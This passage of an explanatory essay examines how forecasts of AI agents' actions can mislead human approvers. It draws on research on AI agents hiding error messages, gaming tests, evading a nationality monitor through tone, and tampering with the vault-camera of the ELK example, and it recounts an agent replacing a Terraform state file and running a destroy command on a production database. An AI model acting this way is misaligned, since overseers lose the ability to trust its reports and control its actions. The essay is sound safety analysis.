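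GPT-5 tried at least one action in the copy in 21 percent of cases, and the smallest Qwen model did so in 7 percent. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in nearly every case, but its average success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did better on average with the copy, by one or two points. When the researchers required agents to simulate actions first, average performance fell further.

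The agents often simulated a single idea to confirm it, or kept replanning without making progress. Tasks with more simulations tended to end worse, partly because agents asked for more simulations when they were stuck. The tasks measured success rather than safety, and current models may handle simulations better. Still, the results fit what Zhao and colleagues found with optional forecasts on newer models.

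Having a person approve the plan avoids part of this problem, because the agent doesn't decide whether anyone consults the forecast, but the person can still misread it.

### The favourable case

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results in favour of predictive guardrails. The system uses a language model to predict both the next screen and the longer-term effect of an action, then compares the prediction with a list of safety rules. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its action and its plan. In one example, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights, and the system predicted that the agent would enter a placeholder password at the prompt. After a warning, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user to type the password.

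Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and on WASP, which tests prompt injection on websites. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against rules without predicting their consequences.

| System | OS-Harm: rules followed | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: rules followed | WASP: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
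| No guard | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, unlike the guard in Zhao and colleagues' office tasks. One likely reason is that a successful injection also distracts the agent from its task, so blocking it helps the agent finish. GPT-4o also completed few of the desktop tasks unaided and had more to gain from guidance. SafePred nearly doubled token use on OS-Harm and roughly tripled the time per task. HarmonyGuard took just as long.

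The results are weaker evidence of long-range foresight. The biggest improvement was on WASP, where Chen and colleagues classify every risk as immediate, and HarmonyGuard achieved most of that improvement without prediction. To test delayed harm, they selected 44 OS-Harm tasks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them (93.2 percent) without a guard, so SafePred could improve only three. It improved all three, but so did a simple safety instruction, although with that instruction the agent completed almost none of the tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain too few delayed harms.

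They also had SafePred label recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe. It was 90.6 percent accurate and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the safe steps. They don't report its recall, the share of unsafe steps it caught, and calculating it from these figures requires knowing what proportion of the steps were unsafe. SafePred would have caught fewer than half of the unsafe steps if one step in ten was unsafe, but about 86 percent if half were.

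*JANUS* (2026) also reports good results from a guard trained to anticipate delayed risks from unfinished tasks. Across four benchmarks, the guard reduced successful attacks while agents remained able to do harmless work.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Even a capable predictor can be wrong because it lacks information about the real system. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that empties the folder named by a setting called `GITHUB_WORKSPACE`. GitHub's build machines normally provide that setting, so the predictor wrongly treated it as present. It was missing on the agent's machine, and the script deleted system programs instead. Software updates cause similar errors. A recent version of `du`, a command that measures file sizes, added the option `-A`, and a model trained before the update can't reliably predict what it does.

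The CASCADE rule is another fact a predictor may lack. Supplying settings and software versions helps only if someone knows which ones matter.

Chance is harder to deal with. If three processes write to the same place at once, the operating system sets their order, which can change from run to run. A predictor that describes only one order may miss the harmful one. An approver can ask for the range of possible outcomes or repeat a trial run several times, though rare outcomes may still not appear.

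Predictors also misjudge how long a program will run. Imgrund and colleagues describe a short program whose result a model may know from memory, so it predicts that the program will finish quickly. In their test, the program was still running after an hour. Because the halting problem is unsolvable, no method can work out in advance how long every possible program will take. A wrong estimate can destroy data. For example, a script that starts a backup, waits ten minutes and then deletes the original data would work on a small test database, but on a large one where the backup takes an hour, it would delete the original before the copy was finished. The script should wait for confirmation that the backup is complete.

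Other people and programs can change the system after a forecast is made. *World Agent* (2026) therefore scores forecasts on everything that changes before the agent's next decision, including changes the agent didn't cause. In the account-deletion example, a customer might log in to an old account an hour after the forecast, and an agent working from the earlier list would delete the account even though it was in use again.

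Imgrund and colleagues show that attackers can also mislead predictors, so a forecast is least trustworthy when the plan involves files or instructions from an untrusted source.

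## Why a chosen plan can look safer than it is

A forecast can be too favorable even when no attacker has interfered with it. An agent that compares several plans will usually propose the one with the best forecast, and that forecast is the most likely to be too favorable. If the same model writes both the plan and the forecast, it may overlook the same harm in both. If developers reward an agent when people approve its plans, it may learn to propose plans whose visible consequences look good.

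### Choosing the best of ten forecasts

Suppose an agent has ten plans for cleaning up a database, and each has a true expected loss of $10,000. The predictor doesn't know this. Its forecasts are right on average for every plan, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $3,000, so about two thirds of them fall between $7,000 and $13,000. Each forecast can be written as

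forecast = $10,000 + $3,000 × Z

where Z is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent proposes the plan with the lowest forecast. The lowest of ten such errors is −1.54 on average, so the approver will on average read a forecast of

$10,000 − 1.54 × $3,000 ≈ $5,400

The plan would still cost $10,000. A single forecast falls below $5,400 only about 6 percent of the time, but at least one of ten does nearly half the time. The chosen plan's forecast is too low unless all ten forecasts are too high, which happens about once in a thousand times.

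Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and calculated its size for different numbers of options. In this example, their figures give:

| Plans compared | Average forecast for the chosen plan | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $8,300 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $6,900 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $5,400 | $10,000 |

The bias runs in the same direction for any forecasts that are right on average before anyone chooses, even if their errors aren't normal or the plans aren't equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which works for losses as follows. The lowest forecast can't be higher than the forecast for the plan with the lowest true loss, and that plan's forecast equals its true loss on average. So the lowest forecast is, on average, no higher than the true loss of the plan the agent picks.

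The chosen plan's loss is underestimated most when all the plans have the same true loss. If three plans have true losses of $7,000, $10,000 and $13,000, the agent picks the best one 73 percent of the time, and the chosen forecast is about $1,600 too low on average. (The 2006 paper put the bias at less than half that because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).) Choosing by forecast is therefore still sensible, but the approver shouldn't take the chosen plan's forecast at face value.

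Errors shared by all the forecasts don't add to the bias. If the predictor misses the CASCADE rule in all ten plans for deleting accounts, every forecast of the damage is too low by about the same amount, and choosing among the plans doesn't make that worse. An error in only one forecast is more dangerous. If the predictor includes the lost invoices in its forecasts for nine plans but misses them for the tenth, the tenth will look safest.

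An agent can cause the same problem with a single plan by rewriting it until the forecast is acceptable. Suppose a company rejects any plan with a forecast above $7,000, and every version the agent writes would really cost $10,000. About 16 percent of versions pass by luck, so the agent needs about six attempts on average. A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives an average of about $5,400 for the forecasts that pass, almost the same as in the ten-plan example. The approver may never learn about the five or so earlier versions.

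Hu and Tang also measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the loop reused the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The selection works the same way with forecasts of harm, though this experiment used test scores.

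More search also gives an agent more chances to find a plan that the predictor systematically misjudges. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a world model's ranking of a large enough set of strategies differs at all from the true ranking, the model must rank some worse strategy above a better one, unless it rates them all the same. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It doesn't establish how much worse the strategy is or whether an agent would find it.

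### Adjusting the number, or asking again

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy and combining it with what the decision-maker expected beforehand. If both true losses and forecast errors are normally distributed, the adjusted forecast is

adjusted = m + w × (forecast − m), with w = s² ÷ (s² + σ²)

Here m is the average true loss of plans of this kind, s is the standard deviation of their true losses, and σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error. In the ten-plan example, all the plans have the same true loss, so s and w are zero and every adjusted forecast is $10,000.

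Suppose instead that true losses also vary between plans, with a standard deviation of $3,000. Then w is one half. The lowest of ten forecasts averages about $3,500, and the adjusted figure is about $6,700, which is the chosen plan's average true loss. Choosing by forecast therefore saves about $3,300 on average compared with picking a plan at random, half the saving implied by the raw forecast.

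The adjustment can also change which plan is best. A plan with a forecast loss of $5,000 and an error of $3,000 has an adjusted loss of $7,500. A plan with a forecast loss of $6,000 and an error of $1,000, perhaps because someone ran it in a sandbox, has an adjusted loss of $6,400, so it is the better choice.

Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. A company could estimate them from past plans whose losses it knows, but it will have few records of rare, expensive failures. The method can work well when there is plenty of data. In one of Hu and Tang's tests with 16 questions, it cut the average error in the winners' measured advantage from 5.0 points to 0.6.

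The other remedy is to have a different predictor make a new forecast for the chosen plan. If its errors are independent of the first predictor's, the new forecast will average $10,000, however low the first one was. Any single new forecast can still be off by thousands of dollars. Similarly, when Hu and Tang rescored on 64 unused questions, the average bias disappeared but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The new forecast also can't be used to choose the plan. If the agent keeps proposing other plans until one gets low forecasts from both predictors, the bias returns.

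Independent errors are hard to achieve. If the two predictors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the new forecast in the ten-plan example averages about $7,700 and removes only half of the bias. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) constructed examples in which the bias survives even when one model chooses the policy and another, trained on separate data, evaluates it. This can happen when both models simplify the world in the same way. They also designed a simulation of placing refugees in cities in which no policy could beat random assignment, and a standard evaluation method still reported employment gains of around 60 percent.

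Two language models could both assume that deleting an account doesn't change other tables. A trial run on a copy of the database doesn't depend on that assumption.

### When the planner is also the predictor

Random errors differ from one forecast to the next, so averaging several forecasts reduces them. Averaging doesn't help when a model lacks a fact such as the CASCADE rule, because every forecast will leave out the same harm.

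*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, from November 2026, tested what a model gains by predicting the results of its own actions. It used ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. A language model rated four actions from 1 to 9 at each of 1,590 decisions from 267 games. One action came from a planning program that knew where everything was, two were other permitted actions, and one couldn't be carried out at that point. The model's choice counted as correct if it led to the shortest possible solution.

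The researchers changed only the note the model read about each action. The table shows the share of correct choices for three open models. Choosing at random would be correct about 26 percent of the time.

| Note about each action | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 27B | Gemma, 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Its own predictions, attached to the wrong actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
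| True result, with success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
| True result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models did use the notes, since false ones hurt and true ones helped. Their own predictions made almost no difference.

The main problem was predicting whether an action would work. Llama described 86 percent of the impossible actions as successful. In one case, the agent was standing at a garbage can and had just seen the CD it needed there. Picking up the CD was the best move, with a rating of 7.34. Llama predicted that going to the garbage can, where the agent already was, would reveal the CD. That prediction raised the useless move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47, making it the highest-rated move. When the note gave the true result, "Nothing happens", the rating fell to 5.04.

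The larger models predicted failure much better, but mostly in decisions where they had already rated the impossible action lowest. They flagged the action in more than 80 percent of those decisions and in about 62 percent of the others. A warning helps an approver most when the agent hadn't already taken the problem into account, and the predictions were weaker in those cases.

Using another model as the predictor helped only when that model had more knowledge. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points but did not help Gemma, and Llama's predictions made both larger models less accurate. Having a second model write the forecast therefore does not guarantee a better forecast.

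Self-prediction raised success rates over complete games. Qwen's rose from 81.3 to 90.3 percent, about as high as with true results (88.8 percent), and Gemma's rose from 70.9 to 76.9 percent. But when Qwen followed a prediction that the object it needed was in a new place, the object was there only 32 percent of the time. Notes that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier gave Qwen two thirds of the benefit. The paper concludes that self-prediction mainly reminds an agent of what it already knows. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that the agent's forecasts are accurate enough to show to an approver.

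The study tested fairly small open models in one predictable text environment, with predictions only one step ahead. It measured how efficient the choices were, not whether they caused harm, and no person read the predictions. The results may not apply to the strongest coding agents, which probably know more about databases but can still lack facts about a particular company's settings.

### A vault with a camera

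*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a plan can look good because the approver sees only part of its outcome. In the paper's thought experiment, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. A predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, then predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

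Many of those actions are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge plans by the predicted footage. The search might find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The predicted footage would then accurately match what the camera would show, which is a diamond on its pedestal. An accurate forecast of PostgreSQL's row count can mislead an approver in the same way.

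Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the footage. They would like to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on easy cases where they know the answer, but two different reporters would give the same answers in those cases. One translates the predictor's representation of what happened, while the other works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The training data can't distinguish them, and the second would report that the diamond is safe even when tampering has made the footage misleading.

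This argument shows that such training isn't guaranteed to produce an honest reporter. The researchers look for any plausible case in which a method breaks, so the argument doesn't measure how often training would fail.

Christiano and colleagues think installing more sensors is worth doing, but expect that it could fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* suggests holding some sensors back, so that the planner's choice never depends on their readings. The planner then has no reason to fake those readings if doing so takes any extra effort, though an outside thief might still want to fool every sensor. For the database, a held-back sensor could be a count of the invoices that isn't used to choose or reward plans.

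In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center, where the three researchers developed the problem, answers several such ideas with cases that it thinks would defeat them. In later work, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the center tries to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will really stay from a prediction that someone will make it appear to stay.

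### Training on partial evidence

In the vault example, the system searches each time for a plan that looks good. Training can also make a model produce such plans habitually. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback when the people giving feedback see only part of what the model did. In this method, people compare examples of a model's behavior, and training rewards the behavior they prefer.

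In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics software, and the evaluator reads only the log. If an installation fails, the agent can hide the error message. An empty entry could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. If the evaluator doesn't suspect a hidden failure strongly enough, training rewards hiding the error message. In another example, the agent produces a long log that the person doesn't want, because a short one would leave doubt about whether the installation had succeeded.

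Lang and colleagues prove that, in their model, these are the two ways such training can go wrong. If training produces behavior that looks best to the evaluator but isn't, and the truly best behavior doesn't look best, then the agent makes people overrate it more, sacrifices real value to stop them from underrating it, or does both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an evaluator who is more likely to prefer an example the better it looks, and a fixed link between what happens and what the evaluator sees.

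Their experiments used small simulated tasks and a simulated evaluator. The agent began hiding errors at exactly the level of trust that the theory predicted. The researchers also told the learning system what the evaluator could see and how the evaluator interpreted it. This produced the best behavior in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs that precisely.

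The model does not cover agents that predict the results of their own actions. Such an agent can use its forecast to influence the approver directly, so this case may be worse than the one in the proof.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a different way to train agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, including rewards the agent obtained by cheating later. Under MONA, training credits each action only with its immediate reward and with an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be:

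reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval on what they predict will happen, not on what happens afterwards. So an agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that will work several steps later, unless the overseer also thinks the preparation is a good idea.

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on hidden tests.

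In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to decide. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality. In the third setting, a simple grid, an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. It learned to do this only with ordinary training.

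Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, in a formal model of the method, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval for the current action, including by misleading the overseer. MONA therefore doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers.

This seriously limits plan approval, because if an overseer approves a plan of 40 actions as one step, any trick the actions carry out together lies within that step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

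The method may also reduce performance, since an agent won't learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognize as good. In early 2025 the researchers proposed it mainly for future systems that cheat in ways people may be unable to detect, and didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

Showing the overseer simulated results can undo the protection. When the researchers based approval on how another, fixed model completed the loan task, the agent went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone. They also cited this result in reply to Liang and colleagues (2025), who proposed showing evaluators simulated outcomes to give models less reason for a different kind of cheating, telling people what they want to hear.

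A more capable predictor can cause a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

Effects observed in a sandbox still give an approver better evidence than a guess. But if a developer later trains the agent on approvals based on those effects, the agent could learn to propose plans that look harmless in the sandbox and do damage elsewhere. This is an inference from the loan experiment. The developer could avoid the risk by keeping such approvals out of the training data.

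### From small experiments to deployed agents

It is conjecture that today's coding agents have learned to propose plans that look safer than they are. The vault example is imaginary, Lang and colleagues simulated their evaluator, and the MONA experiments used short tasks and older models. Some evidence does come from more realistic training. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, who found deceptive behavior after training with evaluators who had limited information or time. The Qwen team's predictor, which learned to praise its own predictions, is another example.

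Approvals could have this effect even if the agent had no intention to deceive. In the account-deletion plan, saving a copy of the accounts table makes the plan look careful. If people approve plans more often when they include a backup step, training on those approvals would teach the agent to include one, whether or not the backup covers the invoices.

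## What evidence would justify relying on a forecast

An approver usually can't check every line of a forecast, so trusting it requires evidence of the predictor's accuracy. That evidence has to come from similar plans, because a predictor that is good at predicting file deletions may miss the effects of a database rule. The evidence also goes out of date when the predictor or the system changes.

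### Qualifying a predictor

A company could qualify a predictor in five steps, applied here to plans that change its customer database:

1. Write down the plans for which people may rely on the forecast. This domain might be commands that change or delete rows in one database, provided the predictor receives the current deletion rules and triggers. A plan that also sends email falls outside the domain, and the approver treats it as if it had no forecast.
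2. Test the predictor on plans that engineers know to be harmful because they have run them on a copy. These should include past incidents and planted hazards, such as a CASCADE rule or a backup that omits a table. Each harmful plan needs a harmless twin, so that a predictor can't pass by flagging everything.
3. Compare its forecasts with those of an independent predictor, such as a program that reads the deletion rules and counts the affected rows. An engineer investigates every disagreement.
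4. Compare forecasts with outcomes once the predictor is in use. After each approved plan, a program records what changed in every table and checks it against the forecast.
5. Stop relying on the forecasts when the model, its instructions, the database rules or the kind of task changes, and repeat the tests before starting again.

This procedure is a proposal, adapted mostly from radiotherapy. The acceptable miss rate depends on how much damage the company can bear. If 1 plan in 100 is harmful and the predictor misses 1 percent of the harmful ones, 1 plan in 10,000 is both harmful and unflagged. A company that runs 2,000 plans a year would have one such plan about every five years. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is an afternoon spent restoring files, but not if it is the permanent loss of the invoices.

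### How many harmful cases a test needs

If a predictor misses a share p of harmful plans, the chance that it misses none of n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Thirty harmful cases without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below about 10 percent, and supporting a claim of under 1 percent takes about 300. One of Caper's test sets had 102 dangerous tasks, so even if Caper had stopped the harm in every one, the results could only have supported a claim that the miss rate is below about 3 percent.

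*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe just because no patient has yet had a particular complication.

The test has to be larger if the company will tolerate a few misses:

| Misses allowed | Harmful cases needed for a claim of under 1 percent |
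|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Allowing no misses keeps the test small but rejects many good predictors. A predictor with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would get through 300 cases without a miss only 22 percent of the time. It would pass the 628-case test, which allows up to two misses, about 39 percent of the time.

The company has to choose the test size in advance and use fresh cases for each new version of the predictor. If it tries ten versions that each miss 1 percent of harmful plans, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one catches every one of 300 harmful plans in its test. This is the same selection bias that makes the best of ten plans look better than it is.

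An upper bound is also the wrong number for some decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using 95 percent bounds to be conservative can backfire when the values go into further calculations. Suppose a predictor has passed 30 cases without a miss, and the alternative is a human reviewer known to miss 5 percent. Choosing the reviewer because the predictor's bound is 10 percent would be comparing a pessimistic figure with a best estimate. If every miss rate had seemed equally likely before the test, the best estimate for the predictor would be 1 ÷ 32, or about 3 percent.

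That estimate depends on the starting assumption. Another standard "neutral" assumption gives 1.6 percent. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the starting assumption on existing knowledge instead. For example, an engineer who knows that the predictor can't read compiled programs should start from a higher miss rate for plans that run them.

### When the test cases differ from the real ones

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same population as the harmful plans the company will face, and both conditions are hard to meet. If engineers write ten harmful plans and make thirty variants of each by changing table names, the predictor may get all thirty variants of a plan right or all thirty wrong. The 300 cases then provide little more evidence than ten independent cases, which support a bound of about 26 percent.

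Test cases that don't resemble real plans can cause a larger error. Suppose all 300 test cases contain harms that are visible in the command, and the predictor catches every one. In actual use, 20 percent of harmful plans cause harm through database rules, and the predictor misses all of those. The test supported a claim that the miss rate was under 1 percent, but the real rate is 20 percent. Adding another thousand cases with visible harms would lower the test's upper bound on the miss rate without correcting this error.

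If a share s of real harmful plans is of a kind the test doesn't cover, the most the company can claim is

miss rate ≤ (1 − s) × tested bound + s

If the tested bound is 1 percent and the tests don't cover 5 percent of harms (s), the total is about 6 percent. The company can reduce s by testing each known kind of harm separately, though testing five kinds with 300 cases each would require 1,500 cases. It can't measure s from the test cases, because s is the share of harms nobody thought to include in them.

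Experience in use gives only limited evidence of how often the predictor misses harmful plans. Suppose the company runs 1,000 plans that the predictor has cleared or that nobody has stopped, and finds no harm. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3 percent of such plans cause harm. But if 1 plan in 100 is harmful, the predictor has been tested on only about ten harmful plans, so its miss rate could still be as high as 30 percent. Testing it on 300 harmful plans in this way would take 30,000 plans, or 15 years at 2,000 a year.

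For this reason, the fourth step compares every forecast with the recorded changes instead of waiting for harm. If a plan was forecast to change 412 rows in one table but changed 2,900 rows in three tables, the mismatch shows that the predictor is faulty, even if nobody needed the extra rows.

### How radiotherapy clinics check a simulated dose

Radiotherapy clinics have approved treatment plans based on simulations for decades. A treatment planning system calculates how much radiation each part of the body would receive from a proposed arrangement of beams. A radiation oncologist judges the plan by that simulated dose before treatment begins.

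Before a clinic uses the software, a medical physicist commissions it by measuring the clinic's own beams, fitting the software's model to them and testing the result. Geurts, Jacqmin and colleagues (2022) set minimum standards for this work on behalf of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) in *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 5.b*. They estimate that commissioning a single photon beam takes two to four weeks, with physicists working a combined 12 to 16 hours a day.

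The tests start with simple conditions and get harder. The calculated dose has to match measurement within 0.5 percent under reference conditions, within 2 percent when one condition changes, and within 5 percent when several do. In the last test, the clinic plans and delivers a treatment to a phantom, a model of a body with radiation detectors inside, and an outside laboratory reads the detectors. If the software is inaccurate for very small beams, the physicist tells the clinical team, which can stop using those beams or take special measurements for them. The clinic then relies on the calculation only within those limits.

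The outside test matters because a clinic's own checks can miss large errors. Geurts and colleagues report that 90 percent of institutions passed a head-and-neck phantom test with lenient limits of 7 percent in dose and 4 millimeters in position, but only 70 percent of the irradiations passed at 5 percent and 3 millimeters. The institutions' own measurements had shown extremely good agreement for plans that failed the outside test.

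Clinics also check individual plans. A separate program can recalculate the dose or the machine settings. *Report of AAPM Task Group 219*, by Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues, calls this practice a mainstay of quality assurance in radiotherapy. For intensity-modulated treatment, which shapes the dose with many small beam segments, many centers also deliver each plan to a phantom and compare the measured dose with the dose calculated for that phantom.

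Miften, Olch and colleagues (2018), in *Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA*, the report of AAPM Task Group 218, recommend limits for this comparison. A plain subtraction of doses would exaggerate tiny shifts in position where the dose falls steeply, so physicists combine both kinds of error in one number, called gamma. With the recommended settings of 3 percent and 2 millimeters, it is

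γ = the smallest value of √[(dose difference ÷ 3%)² + (distance ÷ 2 mm)²]

The software takes the smallest value among nearby points as γ, and a point passes if its γ is at most 1. The tolerance limit is 95 percent of points passing. If fewer pass, the process may have drifted from normal, and the physicist investigates. The action limit is 90 percent. If fewer pass than that, the clinic shouldn't use the plan unless the failures are in places where they can't matter to the patient.

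A clinic can also derive limits from its own past results. In one example from Miften and colleagues, 20 plans had an average pass rate of 96.66 percent, and successive results differed by 1.905 points on average. The tolerance limit is 96.66 − 2.66 × 1.905, or 91.6 percent. A company could monitor its forecasts the same way. For instance, it could track the share of predicted row counts that turn out right and investigate when that share falls outside its usual range.

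The phantom measurement has known limits. It uses a uniform block, so it doesn't test how the software handles lung or bone, and it can't detect that the patient will be lying in the wrong position. A trial run on a database copy filled with invented customers has a similar weakness.

Commissioning can also become outdated. Geurts and colleagues recommend recalculating a set of reference plans every year and after every software upgrade. If the results differ from the originals by more than 1 percent or 1 millimeter, the clinic may have to repeat some or all of the commissioning.

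### The Panama overexposures

Physicists at a clinic in Panama used their radiotherapy planning software outside its tested domain without noticing. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes how the clinic, the National Oncology Institute, used metal blocks to shield healthy tissue from the beam. The software accepted up to four blocks per beam when it calculated a full dose distribution. An oncologist wanted five, so in August 2000 the physicists began entering several blocks as if they were one, tracing the inner edges in one loop and the outer edges in another.

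The software accepted this without a warning. The treatment time came out essentially right if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice as long as it should have been if they ran in the same direction. The on-screen diagram looked the same as when someone had entered the blocks correctly.

The clinic used the wrong treatment times for 28 patients. By the time the IAEA's team arrived in May 2001, eight had died, and the team judged that radiation had probably caused at least five of the deaths. It expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications.

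The clinic had safeguards, but they checked other things. Two physicists verified that staff had copied the numbers correctly from the computer to the patient's chart, but neither recalculated the treatment time. When oncologists noticed unusually prolonged diarrhea in November 2000, the physicists reviewed the charts and found nothing wrong. In February 2001, outside auditors measured doses within 2.1 percent of those prescribed, but they tested a beam with a single block, and nobody had told them about the new way of entering several blocks.

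A manual calculation of the treatment time would almost certainly have exposed a doubling, and the IAEA recommends one for each patient before the first treatment. Occasional sampling would have been much less reliable. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* reports that 478 patients were treated for pelvic cancers in those months. A random sample of ten would have had about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of the 28 who were overexposed.

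The same thing could happen to a company that has qualified a predictor for single deletion commands. If the agent starts bundling several deletions into a script, the predictor will still produce a forecast in the usual format, and the forecast won't show that the tests never covered scripts.

### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

A dose calculation has fairly few inputs, such as beam energy, field shape, depth and tissue density. The physics is the same in every clinic, and the dose usually changes smoothly between tested conditions, so measurements at 10 and 20 centimeters are good evidence about the dose at 15. Software is much less regular. Changing one word in a database's delete rule, from CASCADE to RESTRICT, means that a deletion that would have removed every linked invoice fails with an error instead. Correct forecasts for a hundred tables without such a rule are no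 evidence about a table that has one.

Tolerances don't carry over easily either. Doctors know what a 3 percent error in dose means medically, but a forecast that lists 97 percent of the deleted rows may omit the only table that matters. A company would need different limits for different effects. It could accept a running time that is off by half but require an exact list of changed tables.

Tissue also doesn't adapt to the calculation, whereas an agent can search for plans that its predictor misjudges, and an attacker can plant files that mislead the predictor. A test on ordinary plans can therefore overstate how well the predictor will do in either case.

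Patients usually receive curative radiotherapy in 20 to 25 sessions, which leaves time to notice a mistake. One of the patients overdosed in Panama stopped after six sessions and finished his treatment elsewhere. His total overdose was about 20 percent, and the IAEA's team expected no catastrophic complications. A delete command finishes in seconds, but an agent could delete 50 accounts first and compare every table with the forecast before deleting the rest.

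### What terraform plan previews

Software engineers already have a widely used preview of consequences. Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, sets up servers, networks and databases from text files that describe what should exist. It records the resources it manages in a state file. `terraform plan` compares the text files, the state file and the live system, then lists what Terraform would create, change, replace or destroy. `terraform apply` makes the changes. An engineer can save a plan and apply exactly that plan, and Terraform rejects it if the state has changed since.

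Terraform's preview comes from a program instead of a language model, and it is precise about the resources it covers. It marks some values "known after apply", such as the address a cloud provider will give a new server, because they remain unknown until Terraform applies the plan. Problems such as missing permissions or a name already in use may also appear only then, after some changes have been made. The preview lists a database that Terraform would destroy, but not how many customer records it holds or which websites would stop working.

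The reliability of a Terraform forecast also depends on the state file. On February 26, 2026, Claude Code used Terraform to destroy the infrastructure behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a data-engineering community. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes a longer chain of events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026).

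Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised keeping it apart from the course platform, but he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources, realized it made no sense and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

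The agent started deleting the duplicates one by one. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over his old Terraform folder and didn't notice that the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the course platform. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove what Terraform had created. That seemed logical to him, so he let the agent run it. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of homework and projects.

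The automated backups of the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone, disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours later.

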